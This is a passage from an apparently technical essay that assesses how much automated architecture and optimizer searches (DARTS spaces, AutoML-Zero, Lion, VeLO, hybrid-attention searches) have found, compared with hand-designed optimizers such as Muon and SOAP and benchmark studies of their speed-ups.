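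The searchers were weak mainly because they relied on inaccurate scores. This was partly due to the compute that testing required, since weight sharing became popular because full training took thousands of GPU-days. With accurate scores, the same two strategies worked much better, although neither found the best cells.

### How much came from the training protocol

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on five sets of images, including photographs of sports, indoor scenes and flowers. For each method and dataset, they trained eight architectures from the search and eight random ones from the same space, with identical training. They measured the relative improvement,

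RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r,

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the architectures that the method found and Acc_r is the average of the random ones. This cancels any advantage that a method owes to a better search space or training protocol.

The improvement over random choice was below zero in 13 of the 40 combinations and above 1 percent in only 7. The largest was 2.87 percent. Only one method, PDARTS, beat random choice on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, where developers had tuned most of the methods, the improvement ranged from −0.48 to 0.74 percent.

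Yang and colleagues then held the architectures roughly constant and varied the training. They took random architectures from the space that DARTS searches and trained them on CIFAR-10 under ten protocols. The simplest was plain training, and the most elaborate combined several tricks from recent papers, such as altering the training images, training for longer and widening the network. Accuracy was more than 3 percentage points higher with the most elaborate protocol than with the simplest, while the largest gain from any search on the same dataset was 0.69 points. The best of eight random architectures reached 98.15 percent with the elaborate protocol, only 0.25 points below the record at the time.

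They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space under its usual protocol. The worst scored 96.18 percent and the best 97.56, with an average of 97.03 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Replacing the specialised operations in the space with deliberately crude ones shifted the distribution by only 0.18 points. Retraining the same 32 architectures with a different random seed changed their ranking considerably.

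Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy gains in recent papers on architecture search came from manual improvements to training. The searches received credit for people's work on the training protocol and the fixed structure around the cell.

### What a narrow spread implies

If accuracies in the DARTS space follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 random architectures should score about 97.8 percent and the best of 100,000 about 98.0. Searching a hundred times more would then add less than 0.3 points, and some of that gain would be luck, since part of the measured spread comes from the random seed. Eight random architectures with better training had already done better than this.

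A large share of the candidates in a space like this are good, but the space limits how good the best can be. For the census space, the rankings of Yu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that share. A cell with 93.33 percent accuracy comes about 19,500th and one with 93.02 percent about 57,000th. The ResNet-like cell, at 93.12 percent, would fall between them, so roughly 5 to 13 percent of all cells beat it. This is only approximate, because the two studies may have averaged accuracy slightly differently. At these rates, a random search needs 7 to 22 draws on average to improve on the human design. In spaces of programs built from basic operations, by contrast, good candidates are extremely rare.

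Even testing every candidate in one space reveals little about the best accuracy possible in others. The worst of the 214 random architectures in the DARTS space scored almost 2 points higher than the best of the 423,000 cells in the census, which reached 94.32 percent. Differences in training explain part of this gap, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the training tricks of the day. But they also point to their small set of operations and the limited size of their cells.

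Similarly, in the language results, a network that researchers had designed by hand by 2018 scored 54.4 on the Penn Treebank, better than any of the searched cells that Li and Talwalkar compared, at about the same size. It uses a standard cell, but its output layer mixes several predictions of the next word instead of making one. The searches varied only the cell, so they could not have found this idea. Li and Talwalkar expect that the new output layer would also improve their own best cell a good deal.

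A search confined to one space returns the same result whether or not better architectures exist outside it, so the result is no evidence about whether they exist. Yang and colleagues write that searches of restricted spaces cannot find "truly innovative solutions" because expert knowledge limits what those spaces contain.

Experts built these spaces around the best designs they knew, so an exhaustive search that finds only 17 percent fewer errors seems to be some evidence that small rearrangements of those designs could bring little further improvement. This supports fishing out in a narrow sense, for recombinations of convolutions and pooling in a fixed skeleton, but it does not apply to new operations, new training methods or different overall structures.

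The evidence for weak searchers is just as limited, because the failures in the 32-cell space and the census space came from particular methods with particular shortcuts. They do show that a poor result in a published search cannot establish even that the search exhausted its own space, unless someone has checked the scores against full training.

### Models that people used

In its defense, architecture search has produced models that people used. Google built EfficientNet, a popular family of image classifiers from 2019, by searching for a small network and then enlarging it by a fixed rule. Search also did well when the aim was a compact model. Li and Talwalkar list AmoebaNet-B, which was found by evolutionary search, with 2.8 million weights and an error of 2.55 percent on CIFAR-10. A hand-designed network with 26.2 million weights had an error of 2.56 percent.

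The reply is fair, since a ninefold reduction in size is worth having even if accuracy stays the same. However, the search space probably accounts for much of that reduction. Li and Talwalkar ran a random search in a related space and found a network with 2.2 million weights and an error of 3.03 percent. Their search took 9 GPU-days, compared with 3,150 for AmoebaNet-B.

Recent searches have mostly continued in this direction, trying to make a finished model more efficient to run. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a search that starts from a trained language model and considers several alternative versions of its layers. It estimates the resource use and quality of each version, then solves for the best combination within set limits on memory and speed. For the final model, the search decided how much capacity to cut from each layer of one type.

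### Searches over hybrid attention since 2025

These searches are used most actively on attention. Full attention relates each token to every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention carries forward a compressed summary instead, and window attention covers only a fixed number of recent tokens. Both need less computation on long texts but can lose details from far back. Hybrid models use full attention in some layers and linear or window attention in the rest, which requires choosing the type for each layer.

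Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used search for this decision in *Jet-Nemotron*. They started from a trained model with full attention in every layer and froze the weights of its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They then searched for the layers where full attention matters most and for a linear block to use in the others. In a further step, they designed a new block. They report that their two models match or exceed the accuracy of leading models such as Qwen3 while running 21 and 47 times as fast as one of those leading models.

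The search took 200 billion tokens of computation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, a different team from the one behind Lion, brought this down to 12.3 million tokens, or about 20 minutes on one chip. They worked with a model of 36 layers, and three options per layer allow about 10^17 arrangements. Like DARTS, their method blends the options in each layer and adjusts the proportions by gradient descent. It minimizes

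L_KL + λ × L_cost,

where L_KL measures how far the blend's predictions differ from those of the original model, L_cost is the cost of attention and λ sets the balance between them. At the end, each layer keeps its largest option, and the whole model goes through a further round of training to imitate the original.

The results depend strongly on the baseline. The scores below are for RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. The models use full attention in 5, 9 or 18 layers and linear attention in the rest.

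| Placement of full attention | 5 layers | 9 layers | 18 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 44.1 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| Best earlier selection method | 70.8 | 86.3 | 90.6 |
| DASH, same two options | 73.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 |

With 5 layers, the search gained 29 points over even spacing but only about 2 over the best earlier method. Scores vary widely in this space, unlike in the DARTS space, so a good choice matters a great deal. But a few rounds of work on the problem seem to have found most of the available gain, as the apple-picking model predicts. Adding window attention as a third option raised the scores by less than one point.

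Chen, Zhang and colleagues also report higher RULER scores than Jet-Nemotron's at two of their three budgets, after a search that used 0.006 percent as many tokens. They note that the comparison is not controlled, because the models differ in size, starting point and training. If the result holds up, good placements are fairly easy to find, and a much larger search of the same options would improve little on them.

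Other teams have extended the same approach. The search in *Super Apriel* (2026) includes newer types of linear attention. It uses a fitted model of quality to consider every placement within the resource limit, whereas Jet-Nemotron's search explored only some of them. *JetViT* (2026) applies the idea to image models and reports that two layers of full attention are enough to recover the original performance. In *Distill-then-Replace* (2026), the searched hybrids roughly matched or outperformed the original model in 132 of 162 combinations of model, linear layer and task, and the best placement varied by task.

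Engineers can also design a working hybrid without search. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 62-layer model with evenly spaced attention layers, which make up about 8 percent of the total. The placement of attention layers may matter less when a model trains with its layout from the start than when engineers remove attention from a trained model.

These searches have delivered large savings, but they provide little evidence about undiscovered ideas. DASH chooses between kinds of attention that people invented. Its main objective is to match the original model's behaviour, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that without the cost term the search would favour full attention everywhere. It can find a more efficient way to reach the same performance, but it isn't designed to find a better model.

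A search is still limited by its space when a language model designs that space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), three language models each designed a space for a fluid-flow problem and proposed the same type of network as a starting point. The search improved only the network whose space included a useful alternative to the central layer.

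## Searches that build algorithms from basic operations

A search can find only what its space contains. To widen that space, several teams have built searches that assemble algorithms from operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots, instead of choosing among layers that people designed. The wider spaces contain many more kinds of algorithm, but almost every program in them is useless.

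### AutoML-Zero step by step

In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues searched for complete learning algorithms, each written as a program with three parts. Setup runs once and prepares the memory, for example by choosing starting weights. Predict takes one example and calculates an answer. Learn then receives the correct answer and can change anything in memory. The computer alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then scores the program by running Predict alone on new ones. The program's quality is its median score over several tasks.

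Every line of a program applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices stored in memory. Real and colleagues chose operations that students typically learn by the end of high school. They left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute the gradient from these operations.

Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs, is a simple example. Predict calculates the weighted sum in one line. Learn takes four lines to subtract the prediction from the correct answer, multiply this error by a step size, multiply the inputs by the result, and add that to the weights.

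The search is evolutionary and begins with a population of empty programs. A mutation inserts or removes a line, replaces all the lines in one part of the program, or changes a single input, output or constant. The tasks are so small that one processor core can test 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. The largest experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days.

### How rare good programs are

Real and colleagues measured how common good algorithms are by running long random searches and counting the programs that beat a hand-designed reference. For linear regression, about 1 program in 10^7 did. They report that good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as 1 in 10^12. By contrast, roughly one cell in ten beat a good human design in the architecture spaces of the previous section.

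Even the figure of 1 in 10^7 comes from a simplified search space. The researchers allowed only the operations that the known solution needs and gave each part of the program the same length as in that solution. Linear regression uses four kinds of operation in its four Learn lines. If each line could use any of the 58 operations allowed in later experiments, there would be (58/4)^4, or about 44,000, times as many combinations. Some of the extra programs would also work, but the share of programs that work would probably be far lower.

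Evolution found good programs for linear regression 5 times as often as random search did, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. When the data were nonlinear, random search found nothing. Real and colleagues attribute the difference to evolution's ability to build on partial successes.

They also improved the search method without changing the search space. The table shows how often the search found a program that beat a plain neural network on new tasks. Each row adds one improvement to the row above and summarizes 30 runs, each using 1,000 processes for five days.

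| Search method | Runs that beat the neural network |
|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 0% |
| Plus exchange of programs between processes | 0% |
| Plus reuse of scores for duplicate programs | 13% |
| Plus a second set of images | 27% |
| Plus early stopping of weak candidates | 53% |

Someone who saw only the first two rows could have concluded that the space contained nothing better than the neural network. The improvements mostly let the search try more programs in the same time and test them on more varied tasks, and none gave it any understanding of the problem. The amount of computation also mattered, since the complete method succeeded in only 10 percent of runs with 100 processes and in none with 10.

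### What the rediscoveries show

In a harder experiment, Real and colleagues used small two-layer neural networks with random weights to generate the training data. When the search had only one task, evolution produced a program that contained the correct weights. With more tasks (up to 100), each needing different weights, it found backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients layer by layer.

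The experiment's setup favoured this result. A two-layer network was certain to fit the data, and the search could use only the operations that appear in such a network and its training. The length of each part was also fixed. It is still impressive that evolution combined the operations correctly, but people had already chosen the right ones for it to use.

The next experiment removed most of this help. Programs could vary in length and use 58 operations in both Predict and Learn, and they had to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 images. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best scored 84.06 percent on full-sized images, compared with 82.22 percent for a two-layer network and 77.65 percent for a linear model. Real and colleagues used as much compute to tune these two baselines as to find and tune the evolved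 program. The program made about 10 percent fewer errors than the network, and it was also more accurate on three other sets of images.

Four features accounted for the algorithm's success. It added noise to the input, multiplied pairs of features together, scaled every gradient to the same length, and made predictions with the sum of its weights from all the training steps. The last feature contributed 4.11 percentage points and the noise only 0.16. All four resemble techniques that people already used.

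Searches may rediscover known ideas because useful ideas are few, so any competent search ends up with the same ones. Rediscoveries would also occur if some ideas were much easier to find than others, because people and evolutionary searches would both find the easy ones first. Such differences in difficulty also make capture-recapture estimates of the number of ideas too low.

The details of the experiments fit the second explanation better. Each of the four features takes only a few lines of code, and evolution can add them one at a time. Some techniques also recurred across runs. When training was short, all 30 runs produced algorithms that shrank the step size over time, compared with 3 of 30 when it was longer. With very few training examples, 8 of 30 runs added noise inside the network, compared with none of 30 when there were more. Ideas that appear this often are easy for evolution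 to find, so they are weak evidence about ideas it would find once in a million runs.

The results may also be biased toward familiar ideas, because researchers recognize those more easily. Evolved programs are full of lines that do nothing, so Real and colleagues looked for pieces that recurred in separate runs and tested whether they helped. They could not explain one of these pieces, which used a transformed average of the weights as the step size. It appeared in 24 of 30 runs when the task had ten classes, and in none when it had two. This may be a useful trick that people had missed, or it may just happen to give a good step size on small tasks.

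The evolved programs performed far below the level of modern AI. The best one reached 84 percent accuracy on only two classes of images, while random networks from the DARTS space average about 97 percent on all ten classes of the same images. This is partly because the search space for the evolved programs can't express convolution or batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales values using averages over many examples, and these programs process one example at a time. They also have no loops, so evolution has to discover every layer of a deep network separately.

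### The search that found Lion

Chen and colleagues searched only for an optimizer, leaving the network and the calculation of gradients as they were. Each candidate program takes the weights, the gradient, the step size and two stored variables, and calculates the change to the weights. It can have any number of lines, each applying one of 45 mathematical functions.

They estimate the number of programs with l lines as

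n_f^l × n_v^(n_a × l),

where n_f is the number of functions, n_v the number of variables and n_a the average number of inputs per line. AdamW takes nine lines in this notation. With nine variables and two inputs per line, there are about 10^32 programs of that length, even before counting the different constants they could use.

Chen and colleagues first tried more than 2 million random programs on a small task, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. They then ran an evolutionary search starting from AdamW, with a population of 1,000 and mutations that changed a single line. Evolution did better than both random search and tuning AdamW's constants, even though each of those had four times as much compute. Unlike random search, evolution only had to improve a working optimizer that people had developed over many years.

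Each run used 100 chips for about 72 hours and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Testing a program could take up to 20 minutes on one chip, and at that rate a run had time for only about 21,600 tests. The search could handle more programs because about 89 percent of them duplicated earlier ones. Before testing a program, it worked out how the output depended on the inputs and reused the stored score of an equivalent program if there was one. Only 20,000 to 30,000 programs per run needed testing.

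Many of the duplicates came from the way the search made changes. By the end of a run, about 70 percent of the lines in a program had no effect on its output, and changing one of those lines usually produces the same algorithm again. The duplicates therefore don't show that the search had nearly exhausted its space, even though they might suggest this under the Good-Turing method.

The best score in a run stopped rising after about 300,000 programs. When Chen and colleagues restarted from the best program so far, the score rose again. A plateau can therefore mean that a search is stuck, even though better programs are still within reach. The search used 3,000 TPU-days, which covered five such runs and a second round that started from the best result.

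### Overfitting to proxy tasks

The target tasks took days on 512 newer chips, so Chen and colleagues checked for overfitting on an intermediate task, about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one run, results on the intermediate task began to fall about 15 percent of the way through the search, while proxy scores were still rising. In another, this happened only after about 90 percent. Half of the 50 runs overfitted early, and those that overfitted later tended to find better optimizers.

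They therefore selected programs in stages. Only programs that beat the baseline on a task 10 times the size of the proxy were tested on a task 100 times its size. This removes programs whose advantage doesn't hold on larger tasks, but it can't recover a good method that scored poorly on the proxy and dropped out of the population.

The search may have come close to missing Lion. Lion's advantage over AdamW grows with the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. In one image test, Lion worked best with batches of 4,096 and AdamW with batches of 256. Chen and colleagues think Lion probably has no advantage below 64, the batch size they used in the proxies. A rule that needed batches of several thousand to show any benefit would probably have looked useless in the proxies.

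AutoML-Zero had a related problem. Some evolved programs calculated their step size from another quantity, such as the length of a vector, that happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. On larger images the value was wrong and accuracy collapsed. Real and colleagues had to find these calculations by hand and replace each with a constant they could tune.

### From the raw program to Lion

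The raw program had 21 lines, and removing those with no effect left 12. Chen and colleagues then deleted three more operations by hand because they made no noticeable difference. They also saw that dividing a number by the square root of its square gives only its sign, and that two of the running averages could be combined. With g for the gradient, m for its running average, w for the weights, η for the step size and λ for a factor that shrinks the weights, the result was

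c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Because the sign is always +1 or −1, every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the shrinking. People had already designed optimizers that use signs, but Lion combines the gradients in two ways, keeping a long memory in m and putting more emphasis on the latest gradient in c. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, versions with a single average reached about 78.2 percent accuracy, compared with 79.5 for Lion and 78.9 for AdamW.

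The search therefore found a useful variation on known methods, and people turned it into a simple rule. It also produced programs similar to AdaGrad and AdaBelief, two existing optimizers.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion improved results on ImageNet by up to 2 percentage points and needed up to five times less pre-training compute on a larger image collection. With Lion, one image generator reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. Lion also stores one running average instead of two, which let the researchers train one model on 8 chips rather than 16.

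Their language results depended on the data. On a collection of books, Lion trained the largest of their three smaller models twice as fast as AdamW. When they trained models of up to 7.5 billion weights on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, Lion reached the same perplexity as the optimizer Adafactor and did slightly better on an average of language tasks. They concede that Lion's gains shrink on very large, high-quality datasets and when the training images are strongly altered. This agrees with the near-tie that Wen and colleagues later measured between Lion and AdamW.

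They also acknowledge that the search space favours algorithms similar to the popular ones. It lacks the functions needed for advanced second-order methods, which take account of how the gradient changes as the weights change. The search therefore could not have rediscovered the several such methods already published, or found better ones.

### What a failed search could rule out

With Lion's budget of 3,000 TPU-days, a random search could run 216,000 trials at 20 minutes each. By the formula for missed finds, finding nothing would be good evidence against densities above about 14 per million, provided that the proxy recognized good candidates. Chen and colleagues ran 2 million trials that each used less compute, which lowers the limit to 1.5 per million.

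Much lower densities are out of reach. If one program in 10^12 is good, a random search needs 10^12 trials to expect a single find. At 20 chip-minutes each, that is

10^12 × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 38 million chip-years,

or more than 4 million times the cost of the search that found Lion. Even at 1 in 10^7, the expected cost of one find is 380 chip-years, compared with the 8 that Chen and colleagues used. AutoML-Zero could test 10^12 programs in about three core-years at its top speed, but only because its tasks took a fraction of a millisecond. The cost comes mainly from the testing, so a faster way to write programs would hardly reduce it.

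A failed evolutionary search could rule out somewhat more, because it concentrates on programs close to its starting point. A new line can go in ten places in AdamW and use any of 45 functions and 81 pairs of inputs from nine variables, which makes about 36,000 possible insertions, ignoring constants. Each run makes more than 20,000 tests, so a few runs could cover a good share of these insertions. If many of them gave a large gain on the proxies, the search would almost certainly have found one.

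Two insertions can be combined in more than a billion ways. Evolution will easily find a good pair if the first insertion helps, or at least does no harm, but it has little chance if neither helps without the other. A failed search would therefore be good evidence that AdamW has no large improvements that are common, nearby in the search space and visible on small tasks. It would be almost no evidence about methods that need several new parts at once, work only at scale or use operations outside the search space.

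### Networks that write the rule or replace it

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, guided their search by training a neural network to write formulas for optimizers. They trained a small image classifier with each formula, then used the classifier's accuracy to adjust the network to write better formulas. The search spaces typically held 10^6 to 10^11 formulas, and the building blocks included the complete updates of Adam (the forerunner of AdamW) and another existing optimizer. A search typically took less than a day on 100 processors.

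The search by Bello and colleagues found two rules, PowerSign and AddSign, which take larger steps when the gradient agrees in sign with its running average. They reported gains of up to 0.4 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.7 points on a standard measure of translation quality. Chen and colleagues later tested both rules on two newer image models, tuning the step size and weight decay for each optimizer, and the rules scored 1.2 to 1.6 points below AdamW. These models did not exist in 2017, so the rules may still have been good for the networks of that time, even though they did not work as well as AdamW on the newer ones.

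In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the formula with a neural network that calculates each change to the weights. Training this network took about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times the chip time of the Lion search. They reported that VeLO needed no tuning and usually beat NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, even when NAdamW was given 1,000 tuning trials per problem. VeLO was over 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned step size on more than 14 percent of their tasks.

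*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four larger problems from an independent benchmark. The rival optimizers ran with default settings, which should have favoured VeLO. VeLO achieved the lowest training loss on only one of the four problems, although it also had the lowest held-out loss on ImageNet, and it was not consistently faster. It must also be given the length of training in advance, and changing this number determined whether it reached the target on some problems. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the original tests were too similar to the tasks VeLO had trained on. This is the same weakness as overfitting to a proxy, and training on thousands of tasks had not removed it.

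A larger search has had better results in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The rule for updating the agent is also an algorithm, and people had developed the existing rules over many years. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, considered it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* said that attempts to discover update rules with little built-in structure had so far been unsuccessful.

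*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported a learning rule that beat the hand-designed ones. The search improved the rule using the combined experience of a population of agents in many complex environments, which gave it much more information than one score per candidate. The rule also determined what the agents learned to predict, and some of these predictions anticipated large rewards in ways the team considers new.

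According to a summary of the work, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the first rule, Disco57, achieved an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on a standard set of Atari video games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. Disco57 also worked in three other sets of games that the search had not used. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied set of environments and was stronger than Disco57.

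The earlier failures did not mean that few better rules remained. The successful search used more compute and more varied environments, and it learned from more than a final score, so its result supports the view that the earlier searches were weak. It is hard to tell which of these changes mattered most. The team that built the rule also made the comparison, as with VeLO's first results, so an independent test against well-tuned alternatives would be stronger evidence.

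## What human researchers found in the same years

People kept designing optimizers by hand while the automated searches ran. Muon, which Keller Jordan and his collaborators released in 2024, is the clearest candidate for a better rule that the search that found Lion missed.

### How Muon works

AdamW and Lion calculate the change to each weight separately. But most weights in a language model belong to matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. An NVIDIA study, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), points out that AdamW ignores this structure.

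The gradient for a matrix is itself a matrix, and any matrix M splits into

M = UΣVᵀ,

where V holds a set of input directions, U holds the output direction that goes with each, and Σ holds a strength for each pair. Often a few strengths are far larger than the rest, so an ordinary update changes the layer mainly in those few directions.

Muon keeps a running average of the gradient, as AdamW does, and then sets every strength in that average to 1. The resulting update is UVᵀ, which is orthogonal if the matrix is square and as close to orthogonal as possible if it isn't. If the strengths were 10 and 0.1, the plain average would move the layer 100 times as far in one direction as in the other, while Muon would move it equally far in both.

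Finding U and V exactly takes a lot of computation, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. It divides M by its overall size, so that no strength exceeds 1, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

Each round keeps the directions the same and changes a strength s to a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. With a = 1.5, b = −0.5 and c = 0, a strength of 0.5 rises over four rounds to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. Real implementations use other coefficients, which raise very small strengths faster.

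Muon is closely related to Lion. As Wen and colleagues write the two rules, both mix the running average with the latest gradient. Lion then takes the sign of each number, and Muon applies the matrix operation. The two operations give the same answer for a matrix with a single entry.

SOAP, the other leading optimizer of this kind, builds on a 2018 method called Shampoo, which tracks how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. SOAP uses this to rotate the gradient into coordinates where the correlations nearly disappear, applies an Adam-style update there and rotates the result back. Khona and colleagues note that Shampoo without its running averages produces exactly UVᵀ. The main ingredients of Muon were therefore available years before the search for Lion.

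### Whether the search for Lion could have found it

The appendix to the Lion paper lists the functions its programs could use. Chen and colleagues included arithmetic on individual entries, the length of an array, the dot product of two arrays treated as plain lists, and a few constants. The list has no matrix multiplication or way to swap rows and columns.

So no program in the space could be Muon, however long it was. Every function on the list either works entry by entry or reduces a whole array to one number. If we rearrange the entries of the gradient, weights and stored variables in the same way, the entries of the program's update are therefore rearranged to match but don't otherwise change. With Muon, their values can change. Given a two-by-two gradient with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it returns the ones unchanged, but if both ones are in the top row, it returns 0.71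 for each. The only doubt is that the list may be incomplete, because the main text counts 45 functions and the appendix 43.

Adding matrix multiplication to the list might not have been enough. One round of Muon's approximation takes about nine lines in this notation, as many as all of AdamW. Chen and colleagues had left out loops, which could have repeated those lines, because early tests with loops brought no improvement. They could have supplied the whole operation as one function, but then the main idea would have come from people rather than from the search.

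The small training problems were another obstacle. The language proxy used 2,048 tokens per training step (64 sequences of 32 tokens), while Wen and colleagues tuned their batch size and never used fewer than 400,000 tokens. Matrix-based optimizers do best with large batches, so Muon might well have failed on the proxy even if the search had produced it.

A simpler method, NAdamW, suggests that the proxies affected what the search found. NAdamW dates from 2016 and differs from AdamW in mixing the latest gradient into the running average a second time. The search allowed the one extra line and one changed input that this requires. In tests by Wen and colleagues, NAdamW trained models of 1.2 billion weights about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, but it was slightly slower in the smallest experiment, which was still far larger than the proxies. The search may have tried NAdamW and dropped it because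 it had no advantage at small scale, but Chen and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

AdEMAMix, another human design that has done well in tests, adds a second, slower running average to AdamW. It needs three stored variables, but Chen and colleagues had allowed only two, so that any rule they found would need no more memory than AdamW.

### How much faster the matrix-based optimizers are

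Wen and colleagues list ten recent optimizers whose inventors claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW. They tested several of these, along with older methods, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They trained the models on 1 to 8 times the compute-optimal amount of data, which they set at 20 tokens per weight.

For small models, the researchers changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change lowered it by that much. They then retuned only the settings whose best value depended on the size of the model or dataset. Tuning every setting for a model with 1.2 billion weights would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the best settings with a formula fitted to the smaller runs.

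After this tuning, the optimizers that treat each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times AdamW's speed. The matrix-based ones reached about 1.3 times its speed in models of up to 520 million weights, and none exceeded 1.4. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon and SOAP were about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, no better than NAdamW. Their lower loss also no longer led to better results on other tests. On ten standard benchmarks, the model trained with Muon averaged 67.0 percent and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.2 percent.

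Many of the larger claims came from weak baselines. Several teams had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the peak step size in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million weights. Giving every optimizer the same settings does not make the comparison fair, because Lion works best with a weight decay (the factor that shrinks the weights) of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

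Speed-ups are this sensitive because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, describe the relation as

L ∝ C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is compute and α may be as low as 0.05. A 2 percent change in loss then corresponds to a 40 percent change in compute. The difference between a speed-up of 1.4 and one of 1.1 is only about 1.2 percent of the loss, which a poor choice of settings can easily produce.

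### Why other tests rank them differently

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU-hours for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. On models with 720 million weights, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, which also works on individual weights, and Muon ranked lower.

Wen and colleagues think this is mostly due to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned experiments used about 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per step. Gradients from such small batches are noisy, which favours AdEMAMix and MARS because both average out noise. The two teams probably chose batch sizes to fit their hardware, since small batches suit a few GPUs and large ones suit the 128 chips that Wen and colleagues used.

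This doesn't fully explain the result at 720 million weights, where Semenov and colleagues used a million tokens per step. Wen and colleagues point to tuning as the reason. Their best step sizes for a slightly smaller model were two to eight times larger than the ones Semenov and colleagues chose, and they tuned a separate step size for Muon's input layer. The explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have rerun the 720-million-weight comparison with these changes.

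Batch size also affects Lion. Semenov and colleagues found that it did poorly with 16,000 tokens per step, which they expected because noise can easily flip the sign of a small gradient. It improved greatly at 131,000 tokens, and at 262,000 it was in the group close behind the two leaders. Wen and colleagues used larger batches, and in their tests Lion did slightly worse than AdamW, by a margin that grew with model size.

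Khona and colleagues tested much larger models, with up to 72 billion weights, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Most were mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Muon and SOAP reached a lower training loss than AdamW, and an improved version of SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon. The advantage was clearest with very large batches. AdamW got worse as batches grew beyond 25 million tokens, while the matrix-based optimizers stayed stable up to 100 million.

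The benchmark results were less uniform. At 30 billion weights, the model trained with Muon scored higher in mathematics than the one trained with AdamW, 82.5 percent to 79.7, and was level with it in coding. At 72 billion weights, the Muon model scored higher in coding, 63.5 to 59.0, but lower in mathematics, 80.8 to 84.0. Muon used twice AdamW's batch size in the 72-billion-weight comparison.

Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to the same average size as AdamW's and gave both optimizers the same step size and weight decay, rather than tuning each separately. This could have favoured either one, because the best settings differ so much between optimizers. Still, the result counts against Wen and colleagues' prediction, from fitted curves, that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights. The evidence is indirect, because that prediction was for ordinary models and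 smaller batches.

### Whether the shrinking gain means that few ideas remain

The tests by Wen and colleagues offer some support for the view that few better optimizers are left to find. After years of work by many teams, the best new rules saved about a quarter of the tokens in small models and a tenth in larger ones. The matrix-based rules have quite different designs, yet all gave similar speed-ups, and with long training three of them reached nearly the same loss. We would expect this if they had all reached the same limit.

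However, fishing out means that each new idea brings a smaller gain than the last, whereas here the gain from a single idea shrinks as models grow. People may not have worked out how to use the idea in large models.

Qiu and colleagues take this view. They tuned each optimizer on a model of 190 million weights. For larger models, they used theory to adjust the step size and reduced the weight decay in proportion to the model's width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even with a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW in the largest model.

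Wen and colleagues had adjusted their settings for size, so they avoided the simplest version of this mistake. But they checked their formula at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW, so Muon's settings at that size were an untested prediction. The study by Qiu and colleagues is also limited, because it counts the computation for running the network but not the optimizer's extra work, and its main comparison uses only 20 tokens per weight.

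Some of the same researchers have since recovered part of the gain. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, introduced a method called Hyperball, which can be added to AdamW, Muon or other optimizers. In many layers of a modern network, multiplying all the weights by the same number barely changes the output, so only the direction of the weight matrix matters. Weight decay then works mainly by controlling the matrix's size, which determines how far each update turns it. Hyperball fixes the size directly:

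W ← R × N(W − ηR × N(u)).

Here u is the update from the underlying optimizer, η is the step size, R is the matrix's size at the start of training, and N rescales a matrix to size 1. Each step therefore moves the matrix by a set fraction of its size and then returns it to size R.

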